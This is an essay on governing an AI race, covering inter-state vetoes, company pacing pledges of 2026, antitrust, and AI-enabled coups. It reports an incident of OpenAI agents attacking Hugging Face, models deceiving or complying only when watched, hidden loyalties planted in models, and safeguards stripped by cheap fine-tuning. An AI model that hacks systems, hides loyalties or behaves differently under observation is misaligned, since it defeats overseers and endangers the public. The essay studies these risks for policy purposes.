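A limit on the size of armed forces, such as the number of drones, needs no inspection of AI, but it would not cover advantages that require no new hardware, such as better strategy or cyberattacks. A joint AI project would remove the gap between national projects, but states would first have to give up their own, and it would raise the same worries as a world authority.

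Mutual vetoes come closest to the republican ideal. In the crudest version, each bloc could switch off much of the others' AI compute. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use this power rarely, mainly as leverage to make a leader slow down or share its technology. But a state could also use it to cripple an enemy's economy just before an attack. A veto over unusually large or novel training runs would be safer because existing services would keep working, but it is harder to build. The parties could also use chips whose rules change only when all or most parties sign the change. A state with its own chip industry could still leave the arrangement by making unrestricted chips, but the others would have time to respond.

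In a model of a race between two blocs, Aarne and Petrie find that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in such an agreement, if each values winning at 1.5 times the existing balance and the first to defect has a 75 per cent chance of winning. The result is sensitive to how much the parties value winning. With the same figures, a simpler calculation that gives both defeat and catastrophe a value of zero puts the necessary chance of catastrophe at about 11 per cent. This rises to 56 per cent if winning is worth three times the existing balance. A government that thinks dominance would settle every future conflict in its favour would therefore need to see a very high risk of catastrophe in a race to stay in the agreement.

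The leader and the laggard will also disagree about timing. Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to prefer sovereignty guarantees, which let them keep their lead, and laggards to press for a balance while they still have the military and economic strength to insist on one. The laggard's position weakens as the talks go on, so a confident leader has an incentive to delay. The United States has less reason for that confidence than its share of the chips suggests, because its lead in models is six months.

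## Treating AI companies as parties to restraint

Governments that agree to limit AI will make promises about chips, models and research methods that mostly belong to companies. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If companies can start and stop the dangerous work themselves, it may make sense for them to join an agreement instead of leaving their governments to speak for them.

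An actor is worth having as a party if it holds the dangerous capability, can bind itself, and can be held to its commitments by others. Frontier companies clearly meet the first condition. They have the model weights, the people who know how to train the next model, and the authority to begin or end a training run. Some rent their chips from cloud companies, so an agreement might have to bind those companies too.

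AI companies are less able to bind themselves. A company can sign a contract that a court will enforce, but most of its safety commitments are policies that a new chief executive or owner can drop. Employees who leave also take their knowledge of the company's methods with them.

A company's commitments are hardest for foreign governments to enforce. A domestic regulator can fine the company or close it if it has broken a law. A foreign government can usually only bar the company from its market, which doesn't threaten a company that doesn't sell there. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so Beijing has little to withhold from them.

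### Companies without territory or armies

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021 that the largest technology companies had become sovereign in digital space, where they set the rules and governments struggled to follow. He called the result a "technopolar" world. In 2023 he and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, applied the idea to AI and proposed that companies help govern it alongside states.

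Stephen Walt, a realist at Harvard, replied to the original article that states would remain the dominant actors, and he had good evidence. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. American officials have repeatedly told Nvidia which chips it may sell to China. Every data centre is on some state's territory, where the police can enter it. AI companies write terms of service for their users, but they have no army to keep the police out and no power to tax or imprison anyone.

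Bremmer's view better describes ordinary times, when officials know too little about frontier models to give useful orders. Walt's view fits confrontations, which an agreement also has to survive. But a government that seized a frontier company would still need the company's engineers to tell it whether the models were safe.

The English East India Company had powers of a sovereign state that AI companies lack. It began in 1600 as a group of merchants with a royal charter. Later charters allowed it to make war and run courts, and from 1765 it collected the taxes of Bengal. By the early nineteenth century its army had more than 200,000 men. Parliament first gained real power over the company in 1773, when it needed a loan to avoid bankruptcy. In 1784 Parliament had a board of ministers supervise its political decisions, but the company went on governing much of India until 1858, when the Crown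 took over after a rebellion. The British state always had the legal power to revoke the charter. It still took 85 years after 1773 to replace the company, because the company was doing something profitable that the state was not ready to do itself.

AI companies should be much easier to command than that, as long as governments don't wait too long. If AI ever gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a company would probably have it before any government did, and the company's lack of an army might no longer matter.

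### What companies promised in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July, was a request to the US government and bound nobody, but it is useful evidence of what people inside the companies wanted. Its 1,386 signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. They said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate, and that he would like them to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved. Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces its statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

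Two months later, Amodei (2026) made a fuller proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down. Since about the summer, AI had become much more effective at helping to build better AI, and he had learned from the Hugging Face attack what a swarm of misaligned agents would attempt. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking its computers. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

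His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. In the first, every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside examiners with continuing, employee-like access. They would check that the company followed its own safety commitments, report incidents, and study both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. In the second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way. In the third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

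The responses came within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down immediately without the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know the proposal was a bid for favourable regulation.

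On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

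1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

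The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it acknowledges that laws may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Sacks took it to mean that the companies had accepted responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start".

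A constitution in the republican sense gives one party the power to stop another. The accord leaves every such power inside the company, apart from whatever influence an outside auditor has. None of its four layers limits how fast a company may go. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the companies had already adopted several of the practices, and quotes the signatories' belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This principle doesn't address the case that worries the employees, in which a company would like to be careful but fears that the others won't be. The regular meetings are probably the accord's most useful contribution, because they give rivals a place to work on common rules with the government's approval.

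### How much did Anthropic's delay achieve?

Anthropic went further in November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. To show that it meant this, Anthropic took some first steps itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. No security incident forced the delay. Anthropic also paused some model launches, and it will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones.

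Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks is slightly too low. The two estimates measure different things. A company can lose customers by releasing a product late, but Anthropic's researchers kept working during the six weeks, and whatever they learned will go into the model when training starts.

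The 14-day wait could have a larger effect, though it looks minor by comparison. Lifland estimates that if it stayed in force while AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Each new model would start helping to develop its successor a little later, and the delays would add up over several generations. Amodei's proposed law would begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days. If that wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, Lifland expects it to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

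These figures come from one model with wide uncertainty. They still suggest that outsiders should judge a company's restraint by what happens to its research, since a postponed launch or training run is easier to announce. Rivals can also infer little from the delay about what Anthropic will do in the future. The delay is a sunk cost in Patell and Guest's terms, so Anthropic would lose nothing more by racing next year.

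Lifland has a larger disagreement with Amodei, who writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and seems to think a slowdown among American companies might be enough. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowing down, far more than the American lead over China allows. Amodei wrote in September that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. That lead is about six months, so American companies acting alone could gain less than the year or two he hoped for.

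### Can a company police itself?

David Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but objects to his plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf argues that good intentions will give way to commercial interests whenever the two conflict.

Karpf's best argument is about embedded evaluators. Amodei cites bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they watch. Karpf replies that banks put up with supervisors because the government requires it and can impose enormous fines, whereas an AI company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. He also sees a problem with pay, having seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. He thinks evaluators who earn a fifth of what the employees around them earn will eventually apply for those jobs, and evaluators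 who earn as much will be paid by funders with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Enron, the energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to expose its fraud. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that METR is too small and not really independent, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment support part of this. An evaluator who can't publish can only persuade the company privately. On the other hand, METR had no legal power in its investigation at OpenAI, yet it told the public a good deal about the Hugging Face attack that outsiders couldn't have learned otherwise. Voluntary evaluators can therefore inform the public, but they can't be relied on to stop a company that has decided to go ahead.

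Karpf is less fair about the remedy. In September, Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. In the November essay, he adds that the government should be able to block dangerous releases, and even training and internal use, through a defined administrative process. The essay's proposals, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, would also leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness, even when they comply with the rules. Such a law would supply the force that Karpf finds missing. Karpf's complaint that Anthropic shapes the rules to suit itself would remain, because Anthropic already does much of what the law would demand from its competitors.

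Liability lets victims hold a company to its word without waiting for an official to act, but it works badly for the largest harms. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $5 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to avoid a $5 trillion disaster than a $1 trillion one.

### Competition law

A pact among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) under it. They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged victims include people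 who pay for subscriptions.

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains how the complaint uses the companies' own words. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety worries are fake, but they treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without a waiver as proof of intent.

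A sincere concern for safety would not be much of a defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful and said that argument belonged in Congress. One of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case as a reason courts may be unable to weigh safety against lost competition. Another thinks courts can handle genuine safety cooperation under their ordinary rules. Most of the experts opposed an antitrust exemption, partly because industries have often used safety as a pretext for setting standards that favour themselves, but many wanted the authorities to publish guidance or answer companies' questions about specific plans.

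The government has shown little sympathy. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that sought safety rules and exemptions at the same time. Critics of big business share his doubt. The request is called "a ruse" in the summary at the top of Hanley and Rao's (2026) article in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

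Republican theory partly supports both sides. Competition law is a check on private power, and a handful of companies that could set the pace of AI without answering to anyone would be a small hierarchy. But the law also penalises the joint restraint that might prevent a race. Official guidance would solve only part of the problem, because a Justice Department promise not to prosecute does not stop consumers from suing. It would be cleaner for a law or regulator to set the limit. Each company would then be obeying a public rule, and competitors are free to lobby for such a rule together. Until one exists, companies face the least legal risk when they act alone, as Anthropic did in November.

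### The temptation to defect

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position in its title. Each would do better if all slowed down, but each fears being the only one. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature in July that no actor was willing to stop alone.

Repeated dealings can make cooperation worthwhile, because a company that cheats loses the benefits of the pact once the others find out. The longer they take to find out, the more tempting cheating becomes. Suppose a pact is worth 10 to each company every quarter, an open race is worth 6, and cheating is worth 14 for as long as nobody notices. If the others notice after one quarter and go back to racing, a company does better by keeping the pact as long as it sees at least a 50 per cent chance each quarter of the competition continuing into the next. If they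 take a year to notice, that chance has to be at least 84 per cent. A company that saw a one-in-five chance each quarter of somebody winning for good would therefore keep the pact if cheating were noticed after a quarter, but break it if noticing took a year. The example leaves out the prize for winning, which would make cheating more tempting.

Embedded evaluators could help even without the power to punish, because people inside a company might notice a forbidden training run within days. They would have to be free to tell the other companies, but sharing details of a competitor's plans can break competition law. The evaluators would do better to report to a regulator, which would then tell everyone whether the companies are keeping to the pact.

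Amodei relies on a gentler force he calls the "Race to the Top". When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This probably works well for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing risk reports. It should work less well for slowing down, because a company that gives up its lead becomes less attractive to ambitious researchers. Mowshowitz adds that a careful company at the front, such as Anthropic, pushes its competitors to go faster as well as to act more responsibly.

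### When rivals see companies as arms of the state

Promises between American companies do little to reassure China. The Chinese military writers who saw Google DeepMind as an extension of American power had some reason to. The Defense Production Act lets a president require companies to put government orders first, so a Chinese planner has to assume that Washington could order a company to resume work it had promised to stop. In September, a president who wants American dominance in AI sat among the companies' leaders at a White House ceremony, which probably reinforced that impression.

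Americans have the same suspicion of Chinese companies. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so a promise from DeepSeek or Huawei is reliable only if the Chinese government is willing to let the company keep it. When a company makes a promise to a foreign rival, its own government therefore also needs to promise not to override it.

### Who can stop the company from within?

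A company's internal politics matter for the same reason a state's do. If one person can reverse a policy of restraint, other parties have to rely on that person's character.

Anthropic has the most elaborate internal checks among the frontier companies. Fortune described them in October 2026, based on the company's filing to sell shares. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders' holding company has a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote, which leaves public shareholders with almost no control. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if the holding company has fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

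This structure protects the company well against investors who want it to move faster. It also divides power. The trust can replace most of the directors, who can replace Amodei, while the founders can outvote every other shareholder. But it offers much less protection against a mistake that the founders and the trustees share. If all of them believe that Anthropic must stay at the front to keep AI safe, nobody in the structure has both the power and the motive to make it stop. The people who would suffer from an accident, including those abroad, have no vote.

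The share pledge also has a drawback. Founders who have given away most of their stock have less to gain from recklessness, but they still vote on the company's decisions while having less to lose if it fails.

Formal powers can also fail in practice. OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft and investors pressed for his return. A trust that removed a popular chief executive in the middle of a race might also have to reverse its decision. Altman has postponed a share sale until OpenAI can "make confident safety decisions", which avoids some pressure from the stock market. But Basu also notes a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. At Meta, Zuckerberg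 holds a majority of the votes, so the independent board committee that the accord requires would consist of directors he can replace.

The events of 2023 suggest that employees are a stronger check than boards, at least for now. They are hard to replace and can leave together, and 1,386 of them have signed a demand for tools to slow down. But in 2023 they used that leverage to undo a board's decision, and they will have less of it as AI takes over more of their work.

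### Three ways to include companies

Companies could themselves sign an agreement with one another or with an international body. Private security firms have a similar code of conduct, drawn up in 2010 and now overseen by an association of firms, governments and civil society groups. Firms can join such an agreement without waiting for legislation, and they know better than anyone what limits would work. But the heaviest penalty the overseeing body can impose is usually expulsion, which matters only if customers insist on membership. A pact among AI companies would also face problems under competition law, and China would have no reason to trust it.

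States could instead answer for their companies. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes a state responsible for what its private companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them, so the United States answers for SpaceX's rockets. Under MIRI's draft treaty, states would similarly promise to impose its limits on everyone in their territory. This arrangement gives foreign governments a state that they can hold responsible and put pressure on. However, it relies on officials who may know much less than the company does, and who may not want to learn more if the company is ahead of its competitors. It also gives a government more power over the most capable AI in the country, which is dangerous if that government turns against its citizens.

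Seabed mining rules bind companies both directly and through states. A company that wants to mine the international seabed needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and a member state as its sponsor. The company owes duties directly to the Authority, while the sponsor has to take reasonable steps to make the company comply. But a company can try to escape these rules by turning to a state that isn't bound by them. In 2025, The Metals Company, whose subsidiaries were sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, applied to mine under the law of the United States, which had never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under a similar agreement on AI, companies would find it harder to leave in this way as long as the chips they need came from a few places and the states controlling those chips had all joined.

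A combination suits AI best, because companies and governments each have something the other lacks. States should set the limits, vote on changes and answer for breaches. Companies should have direct duties to admit evaluators and report forbidden work, with penalties that fall on them and not only on their governments. They should also be able to complain to the joint body when inspectors abuse their access. They should not be able to veto the limits, since every limit will cost at least one of them money.

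Direct duties would also restrain governments. If a president secretly ordered a company to exceed the agreed cap, the company would have to choose between obeying and meeting its own obligation to report the run. Many executives would obey, particularly if the order was classified, and the law would need to protect those who refused. But a government that wanted to cheat would have to persuade the company's leaders, evaluators and engineers, any of whom might reveal the order. Under a treaty that bound only states, the government could tell them that the agreement did not apply to them.

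## Keeping checks on rulers when AI replaces soldiers and officials

A government that wants to secretly break an agreement needs engineers who will help. To coerce its own people, it also needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse, leak the plan or desert. David Hume wrote in 1741 that an emperor might drive his subjects like beasts but had to lead his guards by their opinion. If AI could do the guards' work, a ruler would no longer have to persuade human guards.

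### Why rulers have needed other people

Locke's commander of 100,000 men is dangerous only while the men obey him, and the American founders counted on this. In the 46th *Federalist*, James Madison estimated that no country could keep more than one in a hundred of its people in a standing army, which would have given the United States at most 25,000 or 30,000 soldiers. If the federal government turned them on the states, they would face a militia of nearly half a million, led by officers the states had appointed. The constitution also divided control of the regular army between the president, who commands it, and Congress, which alone can fund it, for no more than two years at a time. Deudney treats the militia and this division of control as parts of the union's system of mutual restraint.

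Madison's calculation assumes an army of people. A government that gave each of 30,000 soldiers twenty armed machines would have 600,000 machines, more than the whole militia. Unlike human soldiers, the machines would have no relatives among the people they were ordered to act against.

Human enforcers were never a fully reliable check. Their refusal can leave a lawful government helpless, and a ruler with money can sometimes hire others who won't refuse. The Massachusetts militia defied an elected government when it refused to put down the debtors' rebellion. The governor then turned to merchants, who paid for an army of about 3,000 men.

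If this check fails inside one state, restraint between states weakens too. Inspectors lose the whistleblowers who might have told them about a hidden data centre. Immanuel Kant thought citizens would hesitate to approve a war they had to fight and pay for, but a ruler with an automated army could do without their approval. Every promise the state had made to foreign governments would also depend on one person's intentions.

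External threats can weaken domestic checks on rulers. Alexander Hamilton warned in the 8th *Federalist* that nations in constant danger of war come to accept armies that threaten their own liberty. Fear of a rival's AI could similarly lead a country to automate its forces before it decides who will control them.

### How a small group could seize power

Without AI, people plotting a coup need enough of the armed forces to join them or stand aside, as Tom Davidson explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could remove that need.

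The most open way for a head of state to escape checks on their power is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the head of state personally. Each replacement may look like a sensible way to save money or an urgent response to a foreign rival. Once the systems do enough of the work, the leader can order them to ignore a court ruling or cancel an election. The leader doesn't need to hide whom the systems obey, because armed forces already expect their equipment to obey the commander.

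Hidden loyalties are harder to notice. A company executive or a few engineers could train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve its users. The armed forces might test the model, find nothing wrong and put it into thousands of systems. If the model also helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and the people who planted the loyalty could wait years before using it.

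A group could also seize power through exclusive access to the most capable AI. Suppose a company's leaders had a system far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design. They could use millions of copies of it to pursue their own plans while the government still relied on human advisers. Their AI could break into military systems or design weapons to defeat them, so the leaders would not need to have corrupted those systems beforehand.

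A plot that needs fewer people is much easier to hide. If each participant has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it, a plot of 500 people has a 99 per cent chance of being exposed, while a plot of five has a 5 per cent chance.

Davidson and his co-authors want companies and governments to adopt rules against AI that is loyal to individuals, and to make AI systems refuse to help anyone seize power. Independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties, and strong security would stop insiders from planting them. Developers would disclose what their systems could do and share their best capabilities with several institutions, including those meant to oversee the executive. The armed forces would buy AI from more than one supplier.

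Buying from several suppliers matters because copies of the same model tend to make the same decision. Ten thousand copies of one model may therefore provide only one chance of a refusal, where ten thousand soldiers would provide ten thousand. If a plot needed the cooperation of three independently built models, and each had a 20 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal would be 49 per cent. That chance would be lower if the models had learned from similar data, because their decisions would be less independent.

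### When soldiers refused

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, so they had the formal authority to order an assault on the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. But officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the building, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

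More recently, on the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the legislators out, but he did not do so. A colonel told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. Within three hours of the declaration, 190 legislators had voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their duties passively.

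Refusal doesn't always work. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and other officers led the troops in. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) helps to explain why. He finds that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win, to avoid a civil war. One general's refusal changes little if everyone else expects the order to succeed.

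These cases support Davidson's argument, but they also show that human enforcers often restrain rulers by being slow. The colonel in Seoul only had to keep his men waiting while the legislators voted, which he could do without mutinying. An automated force would have crossed the bridge on time unless somebody had designed it not to.

### Would the machines still need people?

One objection is that a ruler with AI would still depend on other people. Data centres need technicians, electricity and spare parts, and drones need factories. Advanced chips come from a few companies, mostly abroad. Workers could strike, and foreign suppliers could stop deliveries.

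This is a good reason to doubt that a tiny group could rule indefinitely with today's technology, but it offers much less protection during a coup. The Moscow coup lasted three days and Yoon's attempt about six hours, whereas a data centre can run for weeks without new chips. Many people who would refuse to fire on a crowd would also still repair a data centre's cooling pump, especially if they were afraid of the machines outside.

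*Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an article from Georgetown University, argues that states that live on oil need few workers, so their rulers can pay for police and buy off the public without depending on a large middle class. AI could have the same effect in countries without oil. The article recommends boycotts of companies that help with repression. These may work while the companies still need customers, but would have little effect on a ruler who already controlled their machines.

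The article also notes that desk work has proved easier to automate than physical work. Rulers may therefore be able to replace tax officials, censors and intelligence analysts well before they can replace infantry. That leaves time to act before soldiers are replaced, but the officials who would go first are often the people who leak. In South Korea, for example, a deputy head of the intelligence service told legislators about a list of politicians Yoon wanted arrested.

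### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI replaces the soldiers and officials who could refuse a ruler's orders, perhaps the AI could refuse them instead. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to follow instructions loyally unless doing so would require breaking the law. An earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, says that such an agent would interpret laws as lawyers do, assuming that they apply to it as they would to a human.

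O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties on AI agents without giving them the rights of persons. They want compliance built in from the start because punishment can't deter software the way the fear of prison deters an official. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that governments should verify that AI agents obey the law before giving them any official power.

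The proposal could improve on human officials in some respects. *Digital Domination* recounts an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms can reduce arbitrary power because they don't have moods, pride or personal discretion. An AI tax inspector would not take bribes or favour a cousin. But Sparks and Jayaram recognise that an algorithm could simply carry out its creators' will, and in that case removing officials' discretion would remove an obstacle to abuse.

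Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, extend the idea to agreements between states. A government's AI agents would follow its instructions except where these would breach a designated treaty. This could make an agreement less intrusive, because inspectors would check how a state had built its agents rather than watch everything the agents did. Maas and Olasunkanmi would hold the state responsible for its agents' actions, so it could not excuse a breach by blaming the software. They consider it unnecessary and possibly harmful to make the agents legal persons.

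They list support for coups against governments, whether elected or "simply incumbent", among the acts that such a treaty could forbid. Autocrats might welcome this ban, because they have reason to fear ambitious generals who command obedient machines. But the ban would not stop an incumbent from abolishing the next election.

### Who writes the rules and who can change them?

A law-following system is only as good as the law, so where a ruler controls the legislature and the courts, it will enforce whatever they approve. Even in a democracy, the executive usually decides what the law means until a court says otherwise, which may take years. Yoon's martial law decree looked like a legal order, but it banned the activities of the National Assembly. Under the constitution, a president can't suspend the Assembly, and the Assembly can end martial law by a majority vote. An AI commander would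 have had to work this out within minutes and then follow its own reading of the law over the president's.

Treaties have the same problem with an additional party. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could apply the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, or that the parties could write special rules and set up a tribunal. A tribunal is safer because without one, each side's agents would probably learn to read the treaty in that side's favour.

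Checking a model's loyalty is harder still. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the legal part of the proposal is feasible but doubts that developers can make obedience last. Models have deceived people and ignored prohibitions in experiments, so a model might obey the law only while it expected someone to be watching. Auditors can do better with access to the model's weights and training data. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with this access succeeded, and the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. A ruler would have to give auditors the same access, and a foreign government would probably never get it.

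Retraining is the biggest weakness. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Developers have made models more robust since then, but anyone with the weights and enough compute can keep trying. A ruler who can retrain the army's AI can remove its refusals shortly before giving an unlawful order.

The republican remedy is to divide the power to change the model. A legislature's inspector could hold one of two digital keys, and the hardware would run only versions signed with both. Aarne and Petrie propose chips whose rules change only when all the parties agree, which would work in much the same way. Breaking secure hardware takes time, so the protection would be strong against a sudden coup but weaker against a ruler who owned the building where the chips were kept and could spend a year trying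 to break into them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The United States has already had a dispute over who decides what military AI will refuse to do. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". These are the jobs for which rulers have most needed willing soldiers and officials.

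Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from the later appeals court opinion. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

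The government went well beyond ending a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the government ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The court called the government's record in support of these measures "slim".

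The dispute split into two cases because the government had used two laws (Anthropic, 2026, appeal brief). In California, Anthropic won a preliminary injunction in March, and in August the judge set aside the designation made under one of the laws. She found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. In Washington, an appeals court upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing functions the Pentagon considered authorised.

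The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude, though the case isn't over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

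The Pentagon has a serious argument. Thayer (2026) says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that armed forces can't plan operations around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's directors. A supplier that could secretly make military AI refuse orders would also have the kind of hidden influence that worries Davidson and his co-authors. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the court hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon has some reason to distrust a model if it can't tell what the model will refuse to do.

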